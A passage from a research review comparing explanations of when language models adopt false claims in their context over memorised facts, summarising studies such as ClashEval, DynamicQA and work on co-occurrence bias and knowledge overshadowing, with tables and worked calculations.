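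Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the second result may come from a flaw in the approximation. That seems likely, because on the instruction-tuned LLaMA-3-8B the two methods' scores had a rank correlation of 0.76 for open queries and only 0.47 for closed ones. An approximation this loose could easily miss a slight difference. Still, the effect of familiarity is evidently not large enough to show up under every reasonable measure of susceptibility.

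Other results in the same paper don't fit a simple version of the exposure view. Larger models weren't less susceptible on average. For open queries, the mean score was 0.54 for the smallest Pythia model and 0.61 for the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Half of the entities were invented, so the average could hide two opposite trends: larger models may be less influenced by context about familiar entities but make better use of context about unfamiliar ones. Instruction tuning doesn't change exposure in pretraining, yet it raised LLaMA-2-7B's mean score over all queries from 0.34 to 0.57.

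The form of the query mattered even more. On the instruction-tuned LLaMA-3-8B, questions had a mean score of 0.27, while unfinished sentences such as "The capital of Slovenia is" averaged 1.05. An unfinished sentence has more plausible continuations, so its answer distribution can shift more. The same entities appear in both forms, so exposure can't explain this fourfold difference.

### Why the score is not a context-following rate

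A susceptibility score does not measure how often a model accepts a false text, because only six of the 600 contexts for each relation mention the entity in a given query. The other 594 are about different entities, so a question about the capital of Slovenia mostly follows sentences about the capitals of other places, real or invented.

Du and colleagues weight every context equally, so the irrelevant ones can dominate the average even though relevant contexts are usually more persuasive. Suppose each of the six relevant sentences has a persuasion score of 3 nats and each of the others 0.2. The average is 0.23 nats, and the relevant sentences contribute only 13% of it. A low score for a familiar entity may therefore mean mainly that unrelated sentences don't distract the model, which is a benefit of familiarity but not the same as resistance to a direct contradiction.

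The two measures can also disagree about a single conflict. *The Dark Knight* had a susceptibility score of 0.02 nats without any override. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 51% after one context and 49% after the other changes its answer, but its score is only 0.0002 nats.

Du and colleagues compared their susceptibility score with the memorization ratio on Pythia-6.9b. Again, the highest scores fell as the ratio rose, but the two measures were not closely correlated. At low ratios, where the model usually gave up its original answer, susceptibility ranged from low to high. Among closed queries, however, the scores mostly rose with the ratio. Du and colleagues suspect that the experiment's design caused this, because the original answer to every closed query was "yes" and the contexts may have made the model more confident in that word.

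A persuasion score also does not record the direction of a shift. A sentence about Nutter that made the model more certain of Nolan would still score above zero. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) proposes a *targeted persuasion score*, which measures how far a context moves the answer distribution towards a chosen target. When the target is the context's answer, this score comes closer to measuring an override, though it still registers shifts that leave the printed answer unchanged.

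To save computation, Du and colleagues used only the probabilities of the next token, not those of complete answers. If a model remembers David Fincher as a film's director and the context names David Nutter, both answers begin with "David", so the score may barely reflect the change. The contexts are also single templated sentences, unlike an encyclopaedia article or a user's objection. And the Pythia models had no instruction tuning, so their results are a poor guide to how much exposure matters in a model trained to use the documents it receives.

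### Confidence and overrides in ClashEval

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, tested the second step of the exposure argument more directly. They compared the probability of a model's closed-book answer with how often the model followed a document that differed from that answer. Their 1,294 questions cover drug dosages, Olympic records, news, years, names and places. Each question comes with a passage containing the answer, which the researchers altered to make new versions. They multiplied numbers by factors between 0.1 and 10, moved years by up to a century, and changed names to varying degrees, so that Bob Green might become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

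The table gives the results for the cases in which the model's closed-book answer was right and the document was wrong:

| Model | Kept its own answer | Followed the document | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 10.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 6.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 13.7% |
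| Llama-3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 26.3% |

All six models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current ones, but the comparison between models is still informative. Claude Opus and GPT-4o answered almost the same share of questions correctly without a document, 46.3% and 46.7%, yet GPT-4o followed wrong documents about twice as often. GPT-3.5 answered only 34.4% correctly and followed wrong documents about as often as GPT-4o. A model's accuracy without a document evidently doesn't determine how often it follows a wrong one.

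When the document was right and the closed-book answer was wrong, the models followed the document in 79% to 90% of cases, so they distinguished to some extent between good and bad documents. This could be because the models had stronger priors when their answers were correct, or because many of the altered documents were implausible.

To isolate the role of the prior, Wu and colleagues used the three models whose token probabilities are available: GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3. They averaged the log probabilities of the tokens in each closed-book answer, which keeps long answers from looking less certain merely because they have more tokens. With the invented figures from earlier, "Gus" at 0.4 and "Trikonis" at 0.9, the average converts back to a probability of 0.6, while the probability of the whole name is 0.36.

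The researchers sorted the answers into ten groups by closed-book probability and calculated how often the models followed the document in each. In all six subjects, the rate fell as the probability rose. The slopes of the fitted lines ranged from −0.1 to −0.45. At the steepest slope, the models would follow the document 36 percentage points less often for an answer with a probability of 0.9 than for one with 0.1. At the shallowest, the difference would be only 8 points.

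GPT-4o's closed-book probability better predicted what it would do with a document on questions about years than on questions about the news. The news stories came from March 2024, and GPT-4o answered only 8.8% of the questions about them correctly from memory. Most of its answers to these questions were guesses, which may be why their probabilities predicted so little.

These results support the claim that strong priors resist context, but they don't show that exposure produced those priors, because ClashEval doesn't count how often the entities or facts appear in the training text. Answering closed-book, Llama-3 gave its answers a mean probability of 0.73, but only 22.8% of them were correct. On questions about names, the mean was 0.77 and the accuracy was 16.5%. A model can evidently assign a high probability to an answer that has no good basis in its training text.

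Whether the models adopted an altered value depended heavily on the document. The further the value was from the correct one, the less often they adopted it. One question was about the year Frank Thompson Jr. became chairman of a US House committee, which was 1976. Without a document, GPT-4o answered 1975. It switched to 1965 when the document gave that year, but kept to 1975 when the document gave 1899 or 2053. In the toy sum, a text's weight therefore depends on how plausible the text is, and an absurd text has little weight even when the model's memory is weak.

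Sometimes an absurd text improved the answer. Without a document, GPT-4o gave Kharkiv as the birthplace of Ivan Rybovalov, who was born in Simferopol. When the document gave his birthplace as "Simpsonsopolis", GPT-4o answered Simferopol. The similar name may have helped it recall the right city, or something else in the passage may have helped. GPT-4o neither adopted the document's answer nor kept its closed-book answer, so a sum with only those two candidates can't represent the outcome.

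Wu and colleagues also compared a "loose" prompt, which encouraged the model to use its judgement, with a "strict" prompt, which demanded literal adherence to the documents. Under the loose prompt, the model followed documents less often and its closed-book probability had a larger effect. Adding four related documents to the original one reduced GPT-4o's overrides of correct answers from 58% to 38%. Prior strength therefore has an effect, but its size depends on the instructions and documents in the prompt.

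The researchers tested whether the probabilities are useful in practice with a simple correction that keeps the closed-book answer if its average token probability is higher than that of the answer given with the document. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 69.3%. Because answers given with a document had much higher probabilities overall, a second version compared percentiles, which rank each answer among others of its kind. Accuracy rose to 75.4%, but the model wrongly kept its own answer about four times as often as before. A baseline that restored closed-book answers at random, with the same rate of this error, reached only 57.5%. The closed-book probability therefore helps indicate when to distrust a document, at least in a test where many documents are wrong.

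### Does confidence predict overrides better than popularity?

ClashEval doesn't measure popularity, so it can't be used to settle this. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, compared the two using 100 PopQA questions about entities with many page views and 100 about entities with few. The study tested eight models, counting versions with and without extended reasoning separately. In the main condition, the conversation contained the model's closed-book answer, followed by a user message saying that a source named someone else. The model then reasoned step by step, rated its confidence from 1 to 5, and gave a final answer.

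Among the obscure entities, confidence ratings predicted which answers the false claim overrode (p < 0.001), but page views didn't (p = 0.27). Each additional point lowered the odds of an override by about 38%. The average rating was 2.98 when a model followed the false claim and 4.42 when it gave the correct answer. Among the famous entities, ratings and page views each helped predict overrides. Page views also predicted overrides in Jeripity Venkata's earlier test of five models, which included moderately popular entities. Popularity therefore seems to predict differences in overrides between famous and obscure entities, but not among the obscure ones.

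The comparison favours confidence partly because of how the experiment measured it. The models rated their confidence after reading the false claim and reasoning about it, immediately before the final answer, so a low rating may reflect a decision they had already made to accept the claim. Wu and colleagues' token probabilities avoid this problem because they come from answers given before the model sees a document. Splitting the questions into two groups also leaves less variation in page views within each, which makes any effect of popularity harder to detect. The main analysis excludes answers that matched neither name, which were 22% to 51% of responses on obscure entities in the main condition, depending on the model.

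The ratings were also only weakly related to what the models knew. Among the obscure entities, they correlated at 0.134 with whether the model had answered correctly before the conflict, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. For GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, the ratings followed an entity's fame more closely than whether the model knew the fact. For the two versions of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the ratings had no correlation with the final decision when Jeripity Venkata pooled all the prompts. A model's stated confidence is therefore a poor substitute for the probabilities behind its answers.

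A defender of the exposure view can accept that confidence is the better predictor. If exposure works by building prior strength, a good measure of prior strength should predict overrides better than any count of mentions. But once prior strength is known, exposure should not improve the prediction further. Among the famous entities it did, either because a five-point rating is too crude to capture prior strength or because exposure also works in some other way.

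A proper test would compare fact-level counts, closed-book probabilities and overrides on the same questions. Pythia makes this possible because researchers can search its training text and read its probabilities directly. Du and colleagues came close, but they compared their counts with susceptibility scores rather than overrides.

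## The view that competing memories decide

In the toy calculation for *Supercock*, extra pages strengthen the prior only up to a point if a fixed share of them name a rival director. On the view that competing memories decide, how consistently the training text states a fact therefore matters more than how often it mentions the entity.

Training text mentions a famous football club far more often than it mentions *Supercock*, but reports from different seasons name different head coaches, so a model's weights may support several incompatible answers to the question of who coaches the club. Researchers call this an intra-memory conflict, and *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) describes how it makes answers change with the wording of the prompt. *Supercock* has had only one director. If agreement within the training text matters more than how often the text mentions something, a false sentence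 in the prompt should change a model's answer about the club's coach more easily than its answer about the obscure film's director.

The main test of this idea found nearly the reverse.

### Settled, changing and disputed facts

*DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compares three kinds of fact. From PopQA, it takes 2,500 *static* facts, which had no edits in Wikidata, and 2,495 *temporal* facts, which had been edited between 2 and 23 times. Its 694 *disputable* facts come from Wikipedia's articles on controversial issues, in places where one editor had changed words and another had changed them back. A language model turned each of these disputes into a question, and people checked the results. The checkers agreed only moderately, which suggests that real disputes are hard to tell from errors or vandalism.

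Each question came with two passages. For static and temporal facts, one was the original Wikipedia text and the other replaced the right answer with a similar entity. For disputable facts, each passage gave one side of the dispute. The researchers tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2, all with about 7 billion parameters.

They measured conflict within memory by *semantic entropy*. The model answers the same question ten times with random sampling, and software groups the answers by meaning, so that "Nolan" and "Christopher Nolan" count as one. If there are V groups and group g has probability p(g), the score is

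semantic entropy ≈ −(1/V) · Σ log p(g)

Suppose the sampled answers about the club fall into two groups with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4. The score is then (0.69 + 0.92) / 2, or about 0.8. A single group with a probability of 0.97 would score 0.03. The published scores are much higher, probably because a sampled answer several words long can have a tiny probability.

The *coherent persuasion score* measures how much a passage changes a model's answers. It adapts Du and colleagues' persuasion score, which uses only the next token, to compare ten complete answers given with the passage and ten given without it. The researchers again group the answers by meaning and average the KL divergence over every pair of groups, one from each set. If a model's answers are split between the same two coaches with and without the passage, the score is above zero even though the passage changed nothing.

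### Models switched more readily on settled facts

All three models adopted the passage's answer most often for static facts. The table shows what Llama-2 did, with the second and fourth columns worked out from its published accuracy:

| Llama-2 | Switched to the passage's answer | Already agreed with it | Kept a different answer | Gave some other answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static facts | 78% | 6% | 6% | 9% |
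| Temporal facts | 61% | 5% | 9% | 24% |
| Disputable facts | 64% | 1% | 9% | 26% |

The rate of switching was 71% for static facts and 52% for temporal ones on Mistral, and 61% and 45% on Qwen2. Persuasion scores were also highest for static facts in all three models. In the keynote paper *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, Augenstein (2025), one of the DynamicQA researchers, calls the result counter-intuitive, since a document is most useful for facts that change.

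It isn't clear that the models were relying on their memories of temporal facts instead of the passage. Llama-2 kept its own answer only three percentage points more often for temporal facts than for static ones. Most of the difference between the two kinds of fact comes from cases in which it gave neither its earlier answer nor the passage's. A competing memory could have produced these answers, but so could a passage that lists several people who have held the same post.

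The models also had few correct answers for a passage to displace. Without a passage, Llama-2 answered 13% of the static questions and 10% of the temporal ones correctly, and the other two models did worse. Half the passages for these facts were accurate, so many of the switches replaced a wrong guess with the correct answer. The experiment shows how well models use a passage about facts they mostly haven't learned, not whether a false sentence can displace a well-learned answer.

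Semantic entropy didn't show a consistent conflict within memory either. Without a passage, Llama-2 averaged 17.7 for static facts and 17.4 for temporal ones, while Mistral and Qwen2 scored slightly higher for temporal facts. These averages give only weak support to Marjanović and colleagues' claim that models show more internal conflict over changing and disputed facts. The measure also can't distinguish competing memories from ignorance. A model that has learned three coaches of a club may give three answers, but so may a model that has learned nothing about *Supercock* and names directors at random.

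### Which names the text has to beat

The earlier toy calculation suggests that rival memories might help a false text displace an answer only when the text names one of the rivals. Suppose a model gives the club's present coach a probability of 0.5, his predecessor 0.4 and some outsider 0.01, and that a text multiplies the odds of the person it names by 20. Naming the predecessor raises his probability to 0.93, but naming the outsider raises his only to 0.17, which leaves the present coach ahead at 0.42. The outsider would reach the same 0.17 if the fact were settled, with 0.97 on one name and 0.01 on the outsider.

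DynamicQA's replacement names for temporal facts were entities that software rated as similar to the right answer. They weren't necessarily earlier right answers, so the temporal results don't test the case in which a competing memory should matter most. The disputable facts come closer to testing it because Wikipedia editors had proposed both answers. Models still switched less often on disputable facts than on static ones, though the gap was only two points for Qwen2. The disputable questions and passages also came from a different source, which weakens the comparison.

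Another result fits the toy calculation. Marjanović and colleagues found that, before the model saw the passage, the passage's answer was less probable for temporal and disputable facts than for static ones. A name that starts at a probability of 0.001 reaches only 0.02 when its odds rise twentyfold. The passages about changing facts may simply have had to move the model further.

### Edits and popularity as predictors

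If competing memories decide a model's response, the number of edits should predict that response better than popularity does. On the temporal facts, the number of edits had a correlation of −0.27 with Llama-2's persuasion score, against 0.101 for the subject's page views and 0.003 for semantic entropy. The number of edits was the best predictor of the three, but it accounts for only about 7% of the variation. The small correlation with popularity is positive, so passages about popular subjects influenced Llama-2 slightly more, the opposite of what the exposure view predicts.

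Popularity looks more important in a second analysis. Here Marjanović and colleagues used only the cases in which the model either switched to the passage's answer or kept its own, and they estimated the effect of each factor with the others held constant. They describe the calculation in two ways that don't quite agree. However, its baseline for each model matches the share of these cases in which the model switched, so the coefficients can be read as changes in that share, in percentage points:

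| Effect of an increase of one standard deviation | Llama-2 | Mistral | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits to the fact | −8 | −5 | −7 |
| Popularity of the answer | −5 | −6 | −6 |
| Popularity of the subject | −3 | −3 | −4 |

Augenstein describes fact change as the strongest and most consistent sign that a passage will fail to change a model's answer, ahead of popularity, but the table supports a somewhat weaker claim. On Mistral, the popularity of the answer had a slightly larger effect than edits. On all three models, both kinds of popularity made switching less likely, as the exposure view predicts. All the factors together, including semantic entropy, explained between 12% and 20% of the variation.

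Edits are also an indirect measure of conflict in the training text. An editor may correct a typing error in a fact that has never changed, and editors probably neglect entries that few people read. Some of the static facts may therefore be unedited because their subjects are obscure, in which case low exposure could partly explain why context overrode them so easily.

### When a common association displaces a rare fact

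A competing memory can also displace a fact when nothing in the prompt contradicts it. This can produce the same wrong answer about an obscure entity as an override would, though it isn't an override in the sense used here.

Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, studied how co-occurrence affects the factual answers of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters trained on the Pile. For each question, they counted how many documents in the Pile contained both the subject and each possible answer. When asked who owns Bell Labs, GPT-J chose Google. The right answer was Nokia, but Nokia appears with Bell Labs in 1,744 documents and Google appears with it in 5,167. Google has never owned Bell Labs, but many Google engineers used to work there, which may be why the names appear together so often.

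In 38% of GPT-J's errors, the wrong answer appeared alongside the subject more often than the right one did. The share rose from 15% for facts whose right answer appeared in roughly half or more of the documents about the subject to 95% for facts whose right answer almost never did. Part of this rise is inevitable, because when the right answer almost never appears with the subject, nearly any wrong answer will have a higher count.

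The wrong answers themselves are a better sign of *co-occurrence bias*, the tendency to prefer words that often appear with the subject. For the rarest facts, GPT-J's answer appeared on average in 26% of the documents mentioning the subject, and the right answer in about 1%, so the model wasn't just failing to recall a rare fact and picking another word at random.

Choosing the word that most often appears with the subject is usually sensible. When Kang and Choi limited the choices to plausible answers for each type of question, a program that used only this rule got about 60% right, as many as GPT-J. A model can therefore score fairly well by learning which words appear together, without learning how they are related, such as who owns whom. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (Zhang, Li and Wu, 2024) attributes models' difficulty in learning new facts from a small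 amount of text to the same tendency.

Further training on the facts didn't remove the bias. When Kang and Choi trained the models on 70% of the questions with their answers, the models still did worse on the rarer of those facts. Leaving out the facts with the highest counts helped GPT-J learn the rare ones that remained, but it made hardly any difference to facts outside the training set.

### Overshadowing and its fitted law

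Kang and Choi compared counts that happened to occur in real text, whereas Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) set the counts themselves in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*. They define *overshadowing* as a common association making a model ignore the part of a question that requires a rarer answer. When they asked a version of Qwen for a famous African researcher in machine learning, it answered Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian, apparently because "machine learning" had overshadowed "African".

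In one of their training sets, for example, five invented examples asked where different events took place, and the answer was always Dubai. A sixth asked the same about the toy company Majorette moving its headquarters, and the answer was Istanbul. After training, the researchers checked whether the model answered "Dubai" to the question about Majorette.

They define a relative error rate R. It is the rate at which the model gives the common answer to the rare question, divided by the rate at which it correctly gives that answer to the common questions. If P is the number of common examples for each rare one, the fitted relationship is

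R(P) = α · log(P / P꜀)

where α and P꜀ are constants estimated from the results. Take invented values of 0.2 for α and 1 for P꜀, with natural logarithms. At five Dubai examples to one Istanbul example, R is 0.32. If the model gives "Dubai" to 90% of the Dubai questions, it also gives it to about 29% of the questions whose answer is Istanbul. At 100 to 1, R is 0.92 and the figure is 83%. The relationship can hold only over a limited range, because the logarithm has no upper limit and an error rate does.

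Zhang and colleagues fitted the law to models trained from scratch on strings of random tokens, with ratios from 2:1 to 100:1. They then used it to predict the error rates of existing models after further training on invented facts. On average, the predictions were off by 8.0% of the actual rate. Common facts overshadowed rare ones more in larger models, even though larger models recall more facts overall. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models compress what they learn more efficiently and so absorb exceptions into the general pattern.

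The formula is the strictest version of the competition view, because only the ratio between a fact's examples and its rival's matters. According to it, a fact with 1,000 examples and a rival with 10,000 should fare no better than a fact with one example and a rival with ten. But the natural-language training sets contained a single rare example at every ratio, so the experiments show that stronger rivals do more damage to a rare fact, not that a fact with 1,000 examples is just as vulnerable.

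An overshadowed fact can remain in the weights. Zhang and colleagues found the overshadowed word by masking each word of a question in turn, then lowered the probability of answers that the model favoured even without that word. With no further training, this raised Llama-2's accuracy from 41% to 65% on their questions about when events happened. When the prompt contained a document with a substituted answer, Llama-2 gave that answer 26.8% of the time, up from 8.5%. A dominant memory can evidently suppress an answer in the prompt much as it suppresses a rarer memory.

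### Frequency as a guessing rule

A model may also favour a common entity without having any relevant fact in memory. Chan and colleagues studied questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. France appears about three times as often as Brazil in OLMo-2's training text, but Brazil has about 15 times the area. Across 215 countries and territories, mentions and area have a correlation of 0.62 on logarithmic scales. Choosing the more frequently mentioned country is therefore a workable rule, though it fails for this pair.

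To find out when models follow this rule, the researchers trained small models with 163 million parameters and saved copies during training. For each copy, they tested how well three things predicted its choices: which country had appeared more often in its training text, which came first in the question, and which was larger. Frequency mattered most at around step 200 and had lost most of its influence by step 1,000. The models then tended to choose by position in the question. They learned to compare the areas only if their training text contained enough examples of such comparisons.

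The same order appeared in OLMo-2 models, which had no specially written examples. In the earliest public copy of the 32-billion-parameter model, saved after about 0.2% of its main training, frequency was the best predictor of the model's answers in 15 of 18 versions of the task. These included eight of the nine versions that asked for the smaller or lower value, where choosing the more common entity is usually wrong. The model can't have been relying on partial knowledge of the facts in those cases. The 32-billion-parameter model learned to compare areas after about 400 billion tokens, but the models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters never did.

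When Chan and colleagues trained small models on text that mentioned every country about equally often, the early preference for common countries almost vanished, so uneven mention counts seem to cause it. With ordinary text, the preference faded, but late in training the small models were still more accurate when the right answer was the more common country.

If a model ranks France as larger than Brazil because "France" appeared more often in its training data, it has no memory of either country's area. A document that then changes the answer replaces a guess based on word frequency.

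### Where the two views disagree

For a famous entity with one settled fact, such as the director of *The Dark Knight*, both views predict that the model will resist a false text. They disagree when exposure and agreement come apart:

| Case | Example | If exposure decides | If competing memories decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous entity, changing fact | A text names a former coach of Real Madrid as the present one | The model keeps its answer | The model follows the text |
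| Obscure entity, settled fact | A text names Nutter as the director of *Supercock* | The model follows the text | The model keeps its answer |

DynamicQA's results in both rows are evidence against the competition view, because models switched less often on changing facts and more often on settled ones. The first row is weaker evidence because its replacement names weren't chosen from former right answers. A fairer test would give a model the name of a former coach in one prompt and the name of an outsider of similar fame in another.

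The competition view does better when the prompt contains no contrary text. Bell Labs and Nokia appear together in 1,744 documents, so the pair is not obscure. That count alone gives no reason to expect GPT-J to choose Google, but the count for the rival pair does.

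## The view that the text and the request decide

Someone who wants a model to name David Nutter as the director of *Supercock* can reword the false claim or the request without changing the model's memory. On the third view, the wording of the claim and the request usually determines the model's answer, and the film's fame matters only when the wording leaves the answer open. Much of the argument starts from two papers that seem to contradict each other.

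### Swapped names and invented passages

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021), Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues took passages that answered a question and replaced the answer with another name. In the altered passage for a question about whom you meet at the gates of heaven, the guard is Mary Quant, a British fashion designer, but she still has Saint Peter's "keys to the kingdom". They concluded that models rely too much on what they have memorised.

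Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, instead had a language model write a whole passage supporting a false answer. One passage names Néma, a town in Mauritania, as the capital of the Kingdom of France, cites the French government's website, and places the royal palace there. Models usually adopted the answers in these passages.

Jeripity Venkata's *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* reports that Longpre's seven models kept their memorised answers about 47% of the time and that Xie's models followed the text about 96% of the time. The paper puts the gap at 49 points, but it gets that figure by subtracting the rate at which Longpre's models kept their answers from the rate at which Xie's followed the text. If Longpre's models followed the text in all the other 53% of cases, the gap is 43 points. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under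 Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024) cites results for the swapped names in which models kept up to 20% of their answers on Natural Questions and up to 75% on NewsQA, a set of questions about news stories.

Jeripity Venkata attributes the gap to coherence. When only the name is swapped, the rest of the passage still describes Saint Peter, so it also contains evidence for the remembered answer. A passage written from scratch supports only the new answer. In the earlier toy sum, the leftover clues would reduce the weight of the text.

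This explanation is plausible, but the two papers also tested different models. Kortukov and colleagues describe later work by Si and colleagues that applied Longpre's swaps to GPT-3 models, which kept their original answers less often. The method was the same, so some of the gap between the two papers' results probably comes from the models. Jeripity Venkata also did not compare swapped and invented passages on the same questions.

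The amount of text matters too. When Xie and colleagues gave models both passages that agreed with their memory and passages that contradicted it, the models often answered in line with the ones that agreed. Jeripity Venkata reports that when Chen and colleagues supplied 50 to 100 passages at once in a 2022 experiment, models gave memorised answers less than 3.6% of the time.

### One false sentence in several prompts

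Jeripity Venkata's own experiment kept the false sentence fixed and varied the rest of the prompt. It used 450 PopQA questions, split into three equal groups by monthly page views: 27 to 373, 379 to 2,864, and 2,893 to 492,490. For each question, a program randomly picked a wrong answer of the right type, such as another director, and put it in a flat statement.

Five models answered each question closed-book and then with three kinds of prompt. The first contained only the false sentence and the question. The second began with the model's closed-book answer ("You said ..."). The third showed that answer as the model's own turn in a conversation, and the user replied that a new source contradicted it. These runs took 8,970 calls. Another 1,000 calls covered 100 of the questions, with an instruction to use either only the document or only the model's own knowledge.

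The table shows how often the models gave the false answer, first for the least popular group and then for the most popular:

| Model | Sentence alone | Reminder of its answer | Answer in an earlier turn | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% → 98.7% | 98.0% → 91.3% | 95.3% → 71.7% | 11.8% → 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% → 98.7% | 99.3% → 98.7% | 94.6% → 71.0% | 11.8% → 3.0% |
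| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% → 97.3% | 96.7% → 98.0% | 96.0% → 94.5% | 11.8% → 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% → 94.0% | 83.3% → 78.0% | 64.4% → 43.4% | 76.5% → 39.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% → 72.0% | 82.0% → 52.7% | 84.6% → 53.8% | 55.9% → 27.3% |

With the sentence alone, every model except Llama replaced its memorized answers about famous films nearly as often as those about obscure ones. This is hard to reconcile with a simple exposure view, since thousands of web pages naming Nolan didn't outweigh one sentence naming someone else.

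When the conversation already included the model's own answer, the rate of following the sentence fell by 21 to 31 points as popularity rose, for every model except Gemini. DeepSeek's figures should be read carefully because it named neither candidate in 25.5% of these conversations. It followed the sentence in 53% overall, which leaves only about 21% in which it kept its own answer.

Jeripity Venkata also fitted a regression to the conversations in which a model named one of the two candidates. The odds of an override fell by 31% to 40% for each unit increase in the logarithm of page views. Claude's coefficient was −0.391. Assuming natural logarithms, going from 100 to 10,000 views a month adds 4.6 units, which multiplies the odds by

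e^(−0.391 × 4.6) ≈ 0.17

So an override rate of 95% would fall to about 76%. Gemini's coefficient was also negative, but it was no longer significant when the analysis included "neither" as a third outcome.

### What the earlier answer adds

Jeripity Venkata describes the conversation as a case in which memory and text compete directly, whereas the bare sentence leaves memory in the background. But the conversation also puts the model's answer into the prompt, so the context contains two candidate answers, and only in the conversation does the user announce a disagreement. The difference between the columns therefore can't show which of these changes made the models keep more of their answers.

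The reminder is a partial check, since it also puts the earlier answer in the prompt. GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence in 98.2% of cases with the reminder and 84.0% with the conversation. Llama's rates were 70.0% and 72.5%, so the form of the prompt made little difference. Jeripity Venkata suggests that the commercial models treat a reminder as the user's claim rather than as their own earlier answer. That may be right, but announcing a disagreement could produce the same pattern.

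Hedging in the earlier answers may also contribute to the popularity gap. Closed-book accuracy ranged from 40% for DeepSeek to 62% for GPT-5.5, so many of those answers were wrong, and some may have been hedged. Accepting Nutter as the director of *Supercock* doesn't contradict an earlier answer that expressed uncertainty, but accepting a new name does contradict one that flatly gave Nolan. Jeripity Venkata lists hedged earlier answers as something to test in future work.

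Llama's results suggest that knowing the answer matters. With the reminder, it followed the false sentence 83.0% of the time when its closed-book answer had been wrong and 56.6% of the time when that answer had been right. None of the other four models showed a significant difference.

Some of the false sentences were also absurd. One named Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king of about 1800 BCE, as the father of the American politician Rand Paul. Another credited *Breaking Bad*, which first aired in 2008, to John Farrow, a director who had died decades earlier. A model could reject Farrow from the air date alone, even if it could not recall who directed the series. Models have probably learned more such facts about famous entities, so they may reject a false answer about one even when they have learned the correct answer poorly. Jeripity Venkata found such cases in a minority of 60 questions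 on which Llama had resisted the bare sentence. Dropping all 60 reduced the popularity gap in the conversations but did not eliminate it.

### Telling the model which source to use

The instructions had the largest effect. When told to answer only from the document, all five models gave the false answer in every case where they named either candidate. When the models were told to ignore the document, which "may contain errors", and use their own knowledge, Claude's rate of false answers fell to 7.6%.

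That percentage leaves out the cases in which Claude named neither candidate. Working back from the published rates gives these counts for the own-knowledge prompt:

| Model | Gave the false answer | Kept its own | Neither | Rate without "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 | 61 | 34 | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 77 | 18 | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 45 | 49 | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 41 | 40 | 19 | 50.6% |
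| DeepSeek V3 | 63 | 26 | 11 | 70.8% |

Claude's 7.6% is therefore 5 of 66 questions. On another 34 it named neither candidate, perhaps because it couldn't recall the answer and replied that it couldn't. Gemini, which almost never resisted the false sentence in conversation, gave the false answer to only 6 of the 100 questions here, so an inability to use its memory doesn't explain its earlier deference.

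Popularity still mattered under this instruction, but the evidence is thin for three of the models. Four of Claude's five overrides were in the least popular group, one was in the middle group and none were in the most popular. The trend is clearer for DeepSeek (26, 24 and 13 overrides, in the same order) and Llama (19, 13 and 9).

Jeripity Venkata calls the instruction the most powerful variable in the study, since it moved the rate by 29 to 94 points. The comparison favours the instruction because it specified which source to use, and instruction tuning trains models to follow instructions. Most requests don't specify a source. Still, the result shows that the same model can name either director given the same false sentence, depending on what the prompt asks for.

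### Popularity against edits

In the same paper, Jeripity Venkata responded to DynamicQA, which found that the number of edits to a fact predicted resistance at least as well as popularity did. He looked up the Wikidata revision history of all 450 entities. Edits and page views were uncorrelated (−0.002), and the three popularity groups had almost the same average number of edits, between 68 and 77. In a regression that included both measures and pooled the five models, popularity strongly predicted resistance (p < 0.001) and edits didn't (p = 0.89).

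This doesn't refute DynamicQA, because the two papers counted different things. DynamicQA counted changes to the fact in question, whereas Jeripity Venkata counted all changes to the entity's entry. Adding a film's running time, for example, raises the second count but casts no doubt on who directed the film. PopQA's questions are also mostly about settled facts, such as the author of a book. A model has few rival answers to learn for such facts, so popularity has much chance to matter but edits don't. Jeripity Venkata accepts that edits may predict better where facts change.

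### How much weight the study can bear

Jeripity Venkata is an independent researcher working alone, and the paper shows no sign of peer review. It uses page views in place of counts from the training text. The main regressions don't control for whether the model had learned the answer, the type of fact in question or how popular the false answer was. The scoring program searches each reply for matching words of at least six letters, so it could miss a reply of only "Nolan".

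The paper also contains mistakes. Its discussion gives GPT-5.5's rate for the most popular entities in the conversations as 94.6%, but its results give 71.0% for those entities and 94.6% for the least popular. One of the four contradictions the paper sets out to resolve is between Xie and colleagues and a work credited to Augenstein. The reference for that work has the identifier of Xie and colleagues' own paper, so the contradiction may be between two experiments in a single paper.

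These errors affect the description of earlier research more than the new results. The difference between prompts is too large to be explained by the scoring rule, and it appears in models from several companies. The popularity gap in the conversations is less certain, because uncontrolled differences between famous and obscure entities could explain some of it.

### Tasks that call for memory

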